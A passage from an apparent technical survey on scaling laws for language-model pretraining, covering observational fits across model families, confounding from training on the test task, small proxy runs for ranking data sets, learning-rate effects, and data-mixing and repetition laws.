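Fits to existing models became popular because one family of public models (a set that shares most of its recipe) usually has too few sizes for a good curve. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, pooled 77 models from 21 families. They could not just plot scores against compute, because some families score much higher than others with the same compute.

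Instead, they started from the models' scores on standard benchmarks. They used principal component analysis, a method that finds the few weighted averages of the scores that capture most of the differences between models. Three such averages accounted for about 97% of the variation, and the first alone for nearly 80%. Ruan and colleagues treated these averages as measures of capability and linked them to compute and to harder tasks with two equations:

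capability = θ_f × log(compute) + ν_f

log(error / (1 − error)) = β × capability + α

The constants θ_f and ν_f differ between families, while β and α are the same for all families. With three capabilities, β is a set of three weights, one for each. The second equation gives an S-shaped curve, so a task can look impossible for small models before performance improves quickly in larger ones.

Ruan and colleagues usually fitted the curves to 47 models with no more training compute than Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta, and tested them on 30 models with more. The capability measures predicted the stronger models' scores much better than raw compute did. The researchers also published forecasts in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including one with 405 billion parameters. The forecasts held up well on the tasks the researchers highlight.

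Later tests support the forecasts more than the interpretation. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) found that the main "capability" extracted this way is largely a stand-in for model size. A statistical model that separated size from capability and allowed for errors in the benchmarks better predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) describes performance in terms of underlying skills, but a baseline that used only compute and model family predicted slightly better. This suggests that an observational fit can forecast well without identifying the right quantities to change.

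The family constants θ_f and ν_f absorb the effects of the data, the architecture and everything else that a family's models share. A developer who changed the data mixture for a new recipe would change these constants, but couldn't work out from the equations by how much. Ruan and colleagues accept that choosing pretraining settings still requires training models for that purpose.

Even within one model family, the curve's slope may be misleading. All three Llama 2 models were trained on 2 trillion tokens, so a curve through them can't show the effect of using extra compute to train on more text.

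Slopes also vary between families. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) tested probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, in five model families. In every family, the probe's error fell along a straight line on logarithmic axes as the models grew. But each doubling of model size multiplied the error by 0.76 in Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family and by 0.93 in Mistral's Ministral-3. At ten times the size, the error would fall by about 60% in the first family and 21% in the second. The average of the five slopes would predict a fall of about 43%, which is far too small for the first and far too large for the second.

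### Calendar time and training on the test task

Newer models generally score higher than older ones trained with the same compute. A new architecture or optimizer that became common in the meantime could explain the improvement, but so could changes in the training data, which developers increasingly chose to resemble benchmark questions over the same years. König and colleagues therefore single out calendar time as a prominent confounder, because anything that became common in 2024 will be associated with higher scores, whether or not it helped.

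In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) tested how much of the apparent progress came from this kind of data. They distinguish "training on the test task" from cheating, which means training on the actual test questions. A developer who adds other multiple-choice questions to the pretraining data is only preparing the model for the format, and many developers do so openly.

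They took 56 base models, meaning models without later fine-tuning, with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. They split them at November 2023, around the time when technical reports began to mention such practices, and fitted this equation to their accuracy A:

A = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θN

C is pretraining compute, r is the accuracy of random guessing, and c is the point where a model starts to beat guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the advantage of newer models at equal compute. θ was 7.3 percentage points on MMLU, the exam-style benchmark, and 19.1 points on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

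The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same extra data, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. The newer models' advantage shrank to 0.5 points on both tests and was no longer statistically significant. The older models gained much more from the fine-tuning, presumably because the newer ones had already had some similar training.

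Two further experiments support this explanation. In the first, the researchers prepared only some of the older models, which created an artificial gap of 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly larger than the real one. The gap disappeared when they prepared all of them. The second experiment used two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag. Newer models had no real advantage when the test compared the probabilities a model assigned to each possible answer, but they led by about 12 and 11 points when the researchers rewrote the same questions as multiple choice.

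The preparation changed comparisons between families just as much. Before it, the Qwen 1.5 models looked clearly better than Llama 2, while the older Pythia models did no better than guessing. Afterwards, all three families followed much the same curve. Someone using the original scores to choose a data mixture to copy would have picked Qwen's, partly because its models had already trained on material like the test.

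König and colleagues object that scores after fine-tuning measure how well a model adapts to the test, whereas the original question was how pretraining affects capability. Suppose a student who has studied maths for years and one who has not both take an intensive maths course and then get the same marks. That doesn't show that the first student's earlier studies taught only exam technique. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues acknowledge that their causal conclusion requires fine-tuning to resemble the exposure that newer models had in pretraining. It also requires fine-tuning to be long enough that earlier practice no longer matters.

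The objection is weaker for MMLU than for GSM8K. When the researchers compared the probabilities of the answers on MMLU instead of asking for a letter, the newer models' advantage almost disappeared without any fine-tuning, so most of it seems to have been skill with multiple choice. There is no such check for GSM8K, and training on 600,000 maths problems may well teach maths in addition to the format. The GSM8K estimate is also less precise. In a separate causal analysis, the part of the gap not explained by preparation was zero, but with a standard error of 3.2 points, so the data are consistent with a real advantage of up to about 6 points.

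The researchers also tried five harder benchmarks, and the adjustment narrowed the gap between newer and older models on all of them. The gap was no longer significant on three, but newer models kept a significant lead on MMLU Pro and on the most difficult problems in a set called MATH. The fine-tuning data was not designed for those tests, so the remaining lead could be real progress or incomplete preparation.

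Public scores also suffer from selection bias, which fine-tuning cannot fix. Some companies test several private versions of a model and publish only the best score. If ten versions are equally good and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best score will on average be about 1.5 points too high. A researcher analyzing the published models would attribute those points to the company's recipe, even if they knew everything about the recipes of the released models.

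### Many experiments in one training run

A developer who wants the reliability of an experiment without paying for a separate run each time can put several experiments into one run. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), who also helped write the validity framework, put ten experiments into one run. They retrained a 1.5-billion-parameter model from the open OLMo 2 family on 210 billion tokens and compared it with the original. Together, the ten experiments changed only 1.8% of the training data.

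In one experiment, researchers inserted benchmark questions and their answers into a model's training data. The model's accuracy rose by about 1 point on questions that appeared 4 times and by 19 points on those that appeared 144 times. In another, they replaced 0.09% of the data with synthetic maths problems, and the model became much better at problems of that kind. They also repeated five experiments that other researchers had done in separate runs, and all five gave the same broad results. On 10,000 questions unrelated to the experiments, the model scored 55.15%, compared with 55.51% for the original model.

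The danger is interference, where one experiment changes the outcome of another. This could easily happen because all the experiments act on the same parameters. Bordt and Pawelczyk call a set of experiments independent if the probability distribution of each one's outcome is the same regardless of which others are in the run. Checking this directly would take a run for every combination of experiments, or 1,024 runs for ten experiments.

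Their lower-compute test starts from a partly trained model. They train it briefly with data from one experiment replacing about 1% of the normal data, then measure the outcomes of all ten experiments. They repeat this for each experiment, and once more with the data from all ten together. If the data for one experiment changes the outcome of another, the two interfere. They found no significant interference among their own experiments, although the test was unsuitable for one of the ten.

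The test does detect interference where researchers would expect it. Training a model on the answers to ARC-Easy, a set of simple science questions, raised its accuracy on the harder ARC-Challenge by 6.2 points. If a run leaked the answers to both, a researcher would wrongly attribute some of that gain to leaking the ARC-Challenge answers.

A short test on a partly trained model could miss interactions that build up slowly over a full run. The successful replications are some reassurance, but only about the experiments Bordt and Pawelczyk chose. They recommend the design for outcomes that respond strongly to small changes in the data, and advise caution when two experiments target similar behaviour. A developer could reasonably use the design to find out how many times a fact must appear before a model learns it. Testing two sets of refusal examples in one run would be much riskier, because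 each could make the model more likely to refuse all kinds of requests.

The answer also applies to only one size of model. When Bordt and Pawelczyk repeated the run at four sizes, the effects were generally larger in larger models, and the smallest model, with 179 million parameters, did not learn to solve the maths problems at all.

Other single-run studies don't insert anything. König and colleagues describe one by Lesci and colleagues, who studied how a model's behaviour changes when a piece of a word gets its own token. Tokenizers add pieces to their vocabulary in order of frequency and stop at an arbitrary cutoff, so the researchers compared pieces just above the cutoff with pieces just below it. This removes most of the confounding, because the two groups are otherwise nearly alike. But it gives an average effect, which may be wrong for any particular piece.

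### What observational fits are good for

Public models are still the best evidence for some decisions. A company choosing which existing model to buy doesn't need to know why one scores higher, provided the test resembles its own use. Someone planning for the next generation of models can also use the trend in public ones, as long as developers' habits stay the same. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates the highest scores that developers can expect to reach with a given amount of pretraining compute. This limit was stable for most tasks, but it kept moving for mathematical reasoning, where an old curve would have been misleading.

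Researchers can use observational fits to answer some "what if" questions if they make the change themselves. Ruan and colleagues forecast the gain that stronger models would get from chain-of-thought prompting, in which the prompt includes worked examples with the reasoning written out. They tested models with and without it, fitted a curve to each set of scores, and measured the gap between the curves. The models' different histories matter much less here because each model is compared with itself. A developer could study a safety fine-tuning step the same way by applying it to many public models and testing each one before and after.

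A confounded slope can also put an upper limit on the effect of compute. In the toy case, suppose the developer doesn't know how much safety data the public models had, but is confident that larger models had at least as much as smaller ones and that more safety data never increases harmful answers. If no other factor makes the slope understate the effect of compute, a tenfold increase in compute alone could reduce harmful answers by at most 10 points. A developer who needs a 15-point reduction then knows that ten times the compute alone will not be enough.

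## Can small training runs pick the better data for a large one?

Developers most often face a simple version of the data question, in which they have several data sets ready and money for only one large training run. They usually train a small proxy model on each data set and do the large run on whichever scored best. The proxies' scores are poor forecasts of a much larger model's score, but the choice depends only on the order of the options. Suppose small models score 41% with data set A and 39% with data set B, and large models score 63% and 60%. The small models' scores are more than 20 points too low, but A is the better data set at both sizes, so the small runs lead to the right choice.

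Choosing the better data set requires less accuracy than forecasting a loss, because errors that affect every option equally don't change the ranking. The ranking still has to stay the same at the larger size, and checking that means training the large model on the losing data sets too.

### Twenty-five data sets at fourteen sizes

Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) ran that check in *DataDecide*, using 25 data sets. These included well-known web collections such as C4 and DCLM, a collection called Dolma with and without its code or its Reddit posts, the top 10% or 20% of web text as ranked by a quality filter, and blends of Dolma and DCLM. On each data set they trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with about 100 tokens per parameter. They trained each model three times with different random seeds, but stopped the repeat runs early at every size except the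 largest. They set the learning rate and batch size with a formula based only on model size, so models of the same size differed only in their training text and random seed.

The "right" order was that of the 1-billion-parameter models' accuracy, averaged over ten multiple-choice benchmarks and three runs. Twenty-five data sets make 300 pairs, and decision accuracy is the share of them that the small models put in the same order:

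decision accuracy = pairs in the same order at both sizes / all pairs

Ranking the data sets with 150-million-parameter models identified the better one in about 80% of pairs (240 of 300), compared with 50% for guessing. A run at that size takes about 2% of the compute of a run at the largest size, so testing all 25 data sets takes about half the compute of one large run. The share of pairs ranked correctly rose roughly with the logarithm of the compute spent. For the same compute, training a small model to the end and stopping a bigger one early gave similar accuracy.

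The average combines very different results from individual benchmarks. On ARC Easy, a set of science questions, small models could predict the order of the datasets with about 100,000 times less compute than the target. On HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the most plausible continuation of a passage, small models were little use below a certain amount of compute and improved steadily above it. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, only partly trained copies of the 1-billion-parameter models did much better than guessing.

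Decision accuracy also counts every pair equally, whereas a developer mostly cares about the top of the ranking. *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (Viola, 2026) reanalysed the DataDecide results with this in mind. A ranking that put the worst data set first and all the others in the right order would get only 24 pairs wrong, for a decision accuracy of 92%. A developer who followed it would lose 7.6 points of benchmark accuracy, the full gap between the best data set and the worst. No smaller size in DataDecide had a decision accuracy above 89%, so decision accuracy alone can't rule out such a result. The actual losses were much smaller, but the small models' first choice came within one point of the best data set at only 4 of the 13 sizes. A ranking with 80% decision accuracy is therefore better used to draw up a shortlist for a larger test than to make the final choice.

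### Benchmarks that give a reliable order

Whether small models can rank data sets on a benchmark depends on how far apart the data sets' scores are and how much the scores vary by chance. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) measures both. Signal is the difference between the highest and lowest scores among comparable models, divided by the average score. Noise is the standard deviation of a single model's score over its last few checkpoints (saved copies of the model), also divided by the average. If 25 models score between 30% and 40%, and one model's score has a standard deviation of 1 point over its last few checkpoints, the ratio of signal to noise is about 10.

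Across the DataDecide models, the ratio of signal to noise accounted for about 63% of the variation in decision accuracy between benchmarks. Signal alone and noise alone were both weak guides. The noise can be large. On ARC Challenge, accuracy at the 1-billion-parameter size varied by 1.7 points within the last 30 checkpoints. A developer who compares two data sets by their final checkpoints could easily pick one only because its checkpoint happened to score high.

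Averaging the last few checkpoints reduces this noise and takes little extra compute. It raised decision accuracy from 68.9% to 71.3% on an average of 30 benchmarks, when models with 60 million parameters were used to predict the order at 1 billion. Dropping the weaker parts of a benchmark also helps. On MMLU, an exam-style benchmark with 57 subjects, using only the 16 subjects with the best ratios raised decision accuracy by 2.6 percentage points. Some of the noisy subjects are probably badly made. Other researchers had found errors in at least 5% of the questions in 20 subjects, and half of those subjects were among the 20 with the lowest ratios.

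The largest gains came from replacing right-or-wrong scoring with bits per byte, which measures how improbable the model finds the correct answer, adjusted for the answer's length. A small model that gets every hard problem wrong can still find the right answer more or less probable. These are the decision accuracies when 150-million-parameter models predict the order at 1 billion:

| Benchmark | Usual score | Bits per byte |
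|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 74.3% | 95.3% |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 55.0% | 80.0% |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 73.3% | 72.7% |
| HumanEval (writing code) | 74.3% | 95.7% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 46.0% | 76.7% |
| Minerva MATH (harder maths) | 51.0% | 90.0% |

These gains are partly due to an easier target, because Heineman and colleagues score both the small and large models by the probability they assign to correct answers. The right-hand column is therefore about which data set raises that probability more in the large model, but a developer may care more about which one makes the model produce correct answers. Magnusson and colleagues kept the large model's accuracy as the target and used the probability of the correct answer to score only the small models. Decision accuracy for code still rose from near guessing to about 80%, but for maths it stayed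 near guessing and passed 80% only when they changed the target too. The maths figures in the table are therefore weak evidence about which data set will produce a model that solves more problems.

Where the substitution works, it saves a great deal of compute. With probability scores, Magnusson and colleagues could predict the better data set in more than 80% of pairs on MMLU, HellaSwag and several other benchmarks, using 0.01% of the target's compute. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) run a small model over an expert's written solution and record, at each token, measures such as how highly the model ranked the expert's next word and how uncertain it was. On the DataDecide data sets, their best measure ranked the data as well as ordinary benchmark scores did, with roughly 10,000 times less compute, using models of 4 million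 to 90 million parameters.

### An order that flips with the learning rate

Better scoring can't fix a comparison that favours one data set from the start. DataDecide used the same learning rate for every data set at a given size, as most such experiments do. This looks fair, but Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, argue that it is the wrong test. In AI companies, one team typically recommends the data and another then tunes the learning rate and other settings to suit it. The developer therefore wants the data set with the lowest loss after tuning:

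best data set = the D that minimises [the lowest loss(D, λ) over all settings λ]

Each data set has its own best settings, so comparing data sets at a single fixed λ can rank the wrong one first. Wang and colleagues demonstrated this by comparing DCLM with a version from which they had removed more of the repetitive text. They trained a 125-million-parameter model on each, at two similar learning rates that practitioners might well use. At the lower rate, the original DCLM had the lower loss and the better benchmark scores. At the slightly higher rate, the version with less repetition did better on both.

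In another test, they trained 1-billion-parameter models on six blends of web text that an automatic filter had graded as better or worse. At a learning rate of 0.003, the blend with 70% better-graded text looked best. After tuning, the blend with 50% beat it by more than 0.05 in loss. A team that tested only at 0.003 would have discarded useful text.

A short calculation suggests why this happens. Take one step of gradient descent, the basic method of adjusting a model's parameters. The gradient ∇ℓ is the direction in which the training loss rises fastest, and the step moves the parameters the opposite way by a distance proportional to the learning rate η. The loss on separate validation text then changes by approximately

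Δℓ_val ≈ −η (∇ℓ_val · ∇ℓ) + (η²/2) (∇ℓᵀ H ∇ℓ)

The first-order term measures alignment, or how much a step that helps on the training text also helps on the validation text. The second-order term measures curvature using the Hessian, H, which describes how the slope of the validation loss changes as the parameters move. Where the loss curves upwards, a long step overshoots and loses some of the gain. Because the curvature term contains η², it is negligible when η is small and grows faster than the alignment term as η rises.

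Suppose, for illustration, that data set P has an alignment of 1.0 and a curvature of 1,000, while Q has an alignment of 0.9 and a curvature of 600. At η = 0.0001, one step lowers the validation loss by 0.000095 with P and 0.000087 with Q, so P looks better. At η = 0.001, the reductions are 0.0005 with P and 0.0006 with Q, so Q looks better. The two reductions are equal at η = 2 × (1.0 − 0.9)/(1,000 − 600) = 0.0005.

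The remedy is to train the proxy models at a learning rate so low that only alignment matters. Wang and colleagues recommend about 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶, which is ten to a hundred times lower than usual. The resulting models perform poorly because their parameters have hardly changed, and their losses would be useless as forecasts, but they are needed only to rank the data sets.

Wang and colleagues tested this on 23 data sets, with small models from three families and target models of 774 million and 1 billion parameters. They tuned the target models' learning rate, batch size and weight decay separately for each data set, and the whole project took more than 20,000 training runs. They compared the data sets' rankings on the small and target models using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. When the small models were trained at standard learning rates,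 the correlation with the tuned 774-million-parameter model was below 0.75. When they were trained at rates below 10⁻⁴, it rose above 0.92 for all three families.

If the scores follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution, the standard practice's rank correlation of 0.75 corresponds to a decision accuracy of about 78%, which is close to its accuracy in DataDecide. The remedy's correlation of 0.92 corresponds to about 88%, so it removed nearly half of the errors. It also helped substantially at the top of the list, where developers who trusted the first few choices of a standard proxy could end up with a loss more than 0.25 higher than the best data set would have given.

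### Is the small learning rate a partial mechanism?

Wang and colleagues also tested part of their explanation for why their setting works. Over the first 2,000 steps of training, they added up the alignment between each batch of training text and the validation text. At small learning rates, these totals ranked the 23 data sets in almost the same order in the small and large models, with a correlation above 0.98. At higher rates, the small model's loss became a poor guide to the tuned large model, with a correlation below 0.4, but its alignment total remained a good guide, at about 0.88. We would expect this if the first-order term contains the useful information and the other effects of a high learning rate obscure it.

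That makes it a partial mechanism for one part of the process. It explains how the learning rate distorts a comparison and roughly when the distortion is a concern. Wang and colleagues used a short warm-up run to estimate how low the rate needed to be, and their estimates fell within the range where the orders transferred well. But the account doesn't explain why one collection of web text aligns better with the validation text than another, or why the order of alignment is so similar in small and large models. The method depends on that similarity, which is an observed regularity.

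The theory has gaps even within that part. The calculation covers a single step of plain gradient descent, while real training takes thousands of steps with an optimizer that rescales each one. Wang and colleagues also prove that small learning rates preserve the order of two data sets, but only for random-feature models, which are two-layer networks that keep the first layer fixed at random values and train only the second. The proof assumes that the input fully determines the correct output, which is not true of the next word in a text. It also assumes that training gets close to the best solution, but proxies trained at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ stop far short of that.

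The experiments covered only target models of up to about 1 billion parameters and runs that went through their data once. Alignment with the validation text also does not account for how soon a data set will run out, which matters because the best amount of filtering can depend on the compute available. Wang and colleagues mostly used the Pile, a broad collection of text, for validation. A developer using it to choose data for a medical model could get a very stable ranking of data sets that is wrong for medicine.

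The obvious alternative is to tune each small model properly. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found in *Small-Scale Experiments* that the smallest models need this most. With 4 million parameters, 7.9% of randomly chosen settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best possible loss, compared with 28.1% with 134 million. By their figures, a 1-billion-parameter run takes as much compute as 65,536 runs at 4 million, so trying 128 settings on each of 25 data sets would take about a twentieth of the compute of one large run. However, they developed their approach for comparing model designs and warn that comparing data probably needs different techniques. Models with the same loss tend to have the same abilities if they were trained on the same data, but not if the data differ.

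### Crossing curves

A ranking at one size is bound to fail if the order changes between that size and the target. To allow for this, a developer can train several sizes on each data set, fit a curve to each, and choose the data set with the best predicted result. Magnusson and colleagues tried this with a two-step method similar to the one Marin used for Delphi:

L(C) = A/C^α + E

Acc(L) = a/(1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b

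Here L is the loss on a benchmark's answers, C is compute, and the second curve is S-shaped. None of the eight versions tested gave better decisions than ranking at a single size with the same compute. When fitted to every size below the target, the standard version's predictions of the large models' accuracy were off by 3.1 points on average, and the best version's by 2.6. Those errors are large, given that the 25 data sets all lie within 7.6 points of each other on average accuracy, but an error common to all the data sets would not change their order.

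One version with separate terms for parameters and tokens missed by 65 points, probably in large part because every model in DataDecide had about the same ratio of tokens to parameters.

Fitting can still be the better method in some cases. Suppose two training recipes differ only in their data, and x is compute relative to the smallest run:

loss with A = 1.80 + 1.2x^−0.3

loss with B = 1.75 + 1.3x^−0.3

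| x | Loss with A | Loss with B | Better data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.000 | 3.050 | A by 0.050 |
| 3 | 2.663 | 2.685 | A by 0.022 |
| 10 | 2.401 | 2.402 | Almost tied |
| 100 | 2.101 | 2.077 | B by 0.025 |
| 1,000 | 1.951 | 1.914 | B by 0.037 |

The curves cross where 0.1x^−0.3 equals 0.05, which is near x = 10. A developer who ranks the data at x = 1 or x = 3 will choose A and end up with the worse large model. A developer who fits curves through exact measurements at 1, 3 and 10 will correctly choose B, even though A does better in all three runs.

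Real measurements contain random error. Suppose the error in each measured loss has a standard deviation of 0.01, and the developer already knows that the exponent is 0.3. The predicted gap at x = 1,000 then has a standard deviation of 0.026, while the true gap is 0.037, so a developer using the fit picks B about 93% of the time. If the standard deviation of the error in each run is 0.02, that rate falls to about 77%. It would be lower still if the developer also had to estimate the exponent.

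Fitting makes a wrong choice more likely when the curves don't cross. If both recipes had the coefficient 1.2, B would lead by 0.05 at every size. With errors of 0.01, ranking the recipes at x = 1 would be wrong about once in 5,000 times, while the fit would be wrong about once in 37, because extrapolation magnifies the noise. That may be why fitting didn't help in DataDecide. Magnusson and colleagues often saw the curves cross, but they found it hard to tell real crossings from noise, and the success of simple ranking suggests that few crossings mattered. Compute grows only about fiftyfold from 150 million to 1 billion parameters, so a developer planning a run a thousand times larger than the proxies has more reason to expect the order to change.

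At very large scale, the comparison between A and B depends on the constants 1.80 and 1.75, which small runs measure worst. Lourie and colleagues repeated the same fit on separate samples of 128 small runs and got widely different values. They also compared two versions of the transformer, the standard design for language models. The fit predicted that one version would eventually overtake the other, beyond the sizes tested, when each had its own constant, but not when they shared one. Sharing a constant reduces the noise, but it would give the wrong answer for A and B, whose curves cross only because their constants differ.

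Fitting is therefore worthwhile when the gap between two data sets changes steadily with size, by more than the variation between repeat runs of the same recipe, and the target is far beyond the proxies. If the gap stays about the same, ranking is safer and takes less compute. In the example, the gap shrinks from 0.050 to 0.022 and then to almost nothing, so it is worth testing both data sets once more at a larger size. With errors of 0.01, one run on each at x = 100 would pick B about 96% of the time and use a fifth of the large run's compute.

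## Can a curve forecast a change to the data that nobody has tried?

Small runs can rank data sets only after someone has assembled each one and trained a model on it. A developer mixing web pages, code and books can choose any proportions, which gives far too many mixtures to test, even with small models. Researchers therefore fit an equation to the results from a few dozen mixtures and use it to predict the results of the others. Unlike the two-variable law, this equation includes the share of code as an input.

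### Data-mixing laws

Ye, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Laws*, proposed an early equation of this kind. For a model of fixed size trained on a fixed number of tokens, with shares r₁ to r_M of text from M sources, the loss on text from source i is

L_i = c_i + k_i × exp(t_i1 r₁ + t_i2 r₂ + … + t_iM r_M)

Here c_i is the loss that no change of mixture can remove. Each t_ij describes how text from source j affects the loss on source i, and a negative value means that the text lowers that loss.

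They found the formula largely by trial. They first trained small models on five mixtures of GitHub code and web text. After they subtracted a constant from the loss on each source, the logarithm of the remainder fell in a straight line as that source's share of the mixture rose. A power law would not work here because it goes to infinity as the share approaches zero, but a model that has never seen code can still predict some of it.

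Next they trained models on 32 mixtures of code, books and web text, fitted four formulas to 24 of the mixtures, and tested the formulas on the other 8. The formula they chose had an average error of 0.037 on code, 0.007 on books and 0.008 on web text. Guessing the midpoint of the observed losses would have given errors of 0.88, 0.13 and 0.10. Another formula with the same number of constants added the exponentials instead of multiplying them. It was nearly as accurate on books and web text, but its error on code was 0.33, so accuracy on two sources did not guarantee accuracy on the third.

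Suppose r is the share of code in the training data, the loss on code is 0.8 + 1.2e^(−6r), and the loss on prose is 2.5 + 0.1e^(2r). Raising the share of code from 10% to 25% would cut the loss on code from 1.46 to 1.07 and raise the loss on prose from 2.62 to 2.66. If the developer weights the two losses equally, the best share of code is 45%. If code gets only a tenth of the weight, the best share is 17%. The fitted constants are the same in both cases, so the developer has to supply the weights.

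Ye and colleagues point out that predicting a new mixture is mostly interpolation, since each source's share lies between 0 and 1. That makes it easier than predicting the loss of a model a hundred times larger. But the fitted curve can predict only mixtures of sources that were in the fitted runs. If none of the runs included legal documents, researchers can't estimate the constants for them.

To predict losses for larger models, "Data Mixing Laws" trained models of 70 million to 410 million parameters on 20 data mixtures and used ordinary scaling laws to extrapolate each mixture's loss to the target size. It then fitted the mixing law, which predicts loss from the proportions of the mixture, to these extrapolated losses. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on the mixture with the lowest predicted loss matched the final loss of a model trained on the default mixture in 73% as many training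 steps.

Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, put size, data and mixture into one equation. With h_i as the share of source i, their additive law is

L = E + 1/(C₁h₁^γ₁ + … + C_k h_k^γ_k) + A/N^α + B/D^β

The mixture has its own term, so the best mixture is the same at every scale. The survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) points out that this assumes the ranking of mixtures does not change with scale. In a second version, the joint law, A and B depend on the mixture, so the best mixture can change as models grow.

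They fitted both laws to language models with 412 million to 1.4 billion parameters, trained on up to 60 mixtures of seven sources, and tested the laws on new mixtures, using models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. The additive law's average error ranged from 0.31% on C4 to 4.45% on Wikipedia, which would be 0.006 and 0.09 at a loss of 2. The joint law cut the error on Wikipedia to 2.09% but raised the error on GitHub from 1.17% to 2.51%.

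The additive law still led to good decisions. Shukor and colleagues trained four 7-billion-parameter models, each on a different mixture, and tested them on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. The mixture that minimised the predicted average loss on the seven sources scored 32%, and the one that minimised the predicted loss on OpenHermes, a small set of high-quality examples, scored 37%. Equal shares scored 30% and the default proportions scored 25%. Both mixtures chosen with the law beat the alternatives, but the choice of which loss to minimise mattered about as much as having a law at all. The two chosen mixtures differed by five points, as did equal shares and the default proportions.

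The runs used for the fit also took about four times as much compute as one of the 7-billion-parameter runs. Shukor and colleagues later found that 10 to 20 mixtures are usually enough, which would make the method worthwhile for much larger targets.

Other researchers have had uneven results with mixing laws. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Aioli*, found that existing methods gave inconsistent gains because they often set the laws' constants inaccurately. Mixtures chosen with a newer law, from *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026), gave lower perplexity than those chosen with either Ye's or Shukor's law in all four settings tested. The newer law comes from a theory which assumes that different kinds of text share basic skills but need separate specialised ones, which compete for a model's limited capacity. Even a partial account of the mechanism may therefore help in choosing the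 form of the curve.

### Quality, repetition and the best filter

In practice the best text is scarce, and a developer who wants more of it has to repeat it. Shukor and colleagues assume that every source has an endless supply of fresh text, but Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *InfoLaw*, developed a law that covers repetition. They scored web documents for quality, sorted them into six tiers, and discarded the lowest. Their "high quality" recipe took 80% of its tokens from the top 5% of documents. The training set was as large as the pool it came from, so the model saw the top tier 16 times.

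A plain power law relating loss to compute failed on this data. Liu and colleagues fitted it to models with 252 million to 1.2 billion parameters, and it matched them well. For larger models, it predicted lower losses than they actually reached. InfoLaw corrects this by replacing compute with an estimate of the total information that the model gains:

information = log K × Σ f_d M_d (1 − e^(−λR_d / log K))

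loss = 3.74 × information^(−0.044)

K is the number of training tokens. For each tier d, M_d is the number of different tokens used, R_d is the average number of times the model trains on them, and f_d is the value of a token of that quality. In the fit, a token was worth about 40% as much as one from the tier above. The constant λ sets how quickly repetition loses its value. It is higher for larger models, because they learn more from their first few passes over a text and so have less to gain from the sixteenth.

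If λ/log K is 0.1, the value of another pass over the top tier shrinks by about a tenth each time. After roughly nine passes, it is down to 40% of its original value, and fresh text from the second tier is just as useful. If λ doubles because the model is larger, this happens after fewer than five passes. The recipes Liu and colleagues calculated follow this pattern. With 300 billion training tokens and a pool of 500 billion, the best share for the top tier was 76% for a 1.2-billion-parameter model and 55% for a 7-billion-parameter model. With a trillion training tokens, the larger model's share fell to 40%.

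The fit used 27 runs, with three recipes at each of nine model sizes. On new recipes and on models of up to 7 billion parameters, the average error in loss was 0.15% and the largest was 0.96%. These figures make the fit seem more accurate than it is, because loss changes slowly as information increases. By the fitted equation, cutting the loss by 1% takes about 26% more information, so the largest error is equivalent to misjudging the information by nearly a quarter.

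Choosing between recipes is a harder test. On 25 new recipes at 1.2 billion parameters, the correlation between InfoLaw's predicted losses and the actual losses was 0.76. If the losses are roughly normally distributed, this means InfoLaw would rank about 77% of recipe pairs correctly. Small proxy models in DataDecide ranked a similar share correctly, but InfoLaw doesn't need a separate run for each recipe. A developer could use it to narrow thousands of recipes to a handful and then test those.

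One constant also seems to depend on something outside the equation. When Liu and colleagues trained models on many more tokens for their size, the results fell on a second curve, nearly parallel to the first. They have no theoretical explanation for the shift. But the value they assigned to each quality tier hardly changed when they repeated the fit on another web dataset, though both came from the same web archive.

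The same trade-off can reverse a decision about filtering. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (Goyal, Maini and colleagues, 2024) trained models to match images with captions, using either a full set of 128 million image-caption pairs or the 10% that a popular filter rated best. When training covered 128 million samples, including repeats, filtering raised average accuracy across 18 tasks by 7.5 points. Beyond about 450 million samples, the unfiltered data did better. By then, training on the filtered set had used each pair about 35 times.

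They also varied how strict the filter was. With 32 million samples, keeping the top 10–20% worked best and keeping the top 40% worked worst, while with 640 million the order was reversed. A curve relating accuracy to strictness would therefore slope in opposite directions at the two budgets. Language models rarely repeat their data 35 times, so the crossover figure does not apply to them. But the number of repeats has to be an input to the curve, and a developer can calculate it before training starts.

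Knowing the total number of tokens and how often they repeat is not enough either. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) compared several laws for mixing a scarce source with a plentiful one. One that accounted for repetition but treated all tokens as interchangeable failed completely to predict the best mixture.

### When new data change the slope

New data can change a scaling law either by lowering the loss by a similar proportion at every scale or by changing the exponent. The two effects look the same in a single small run.

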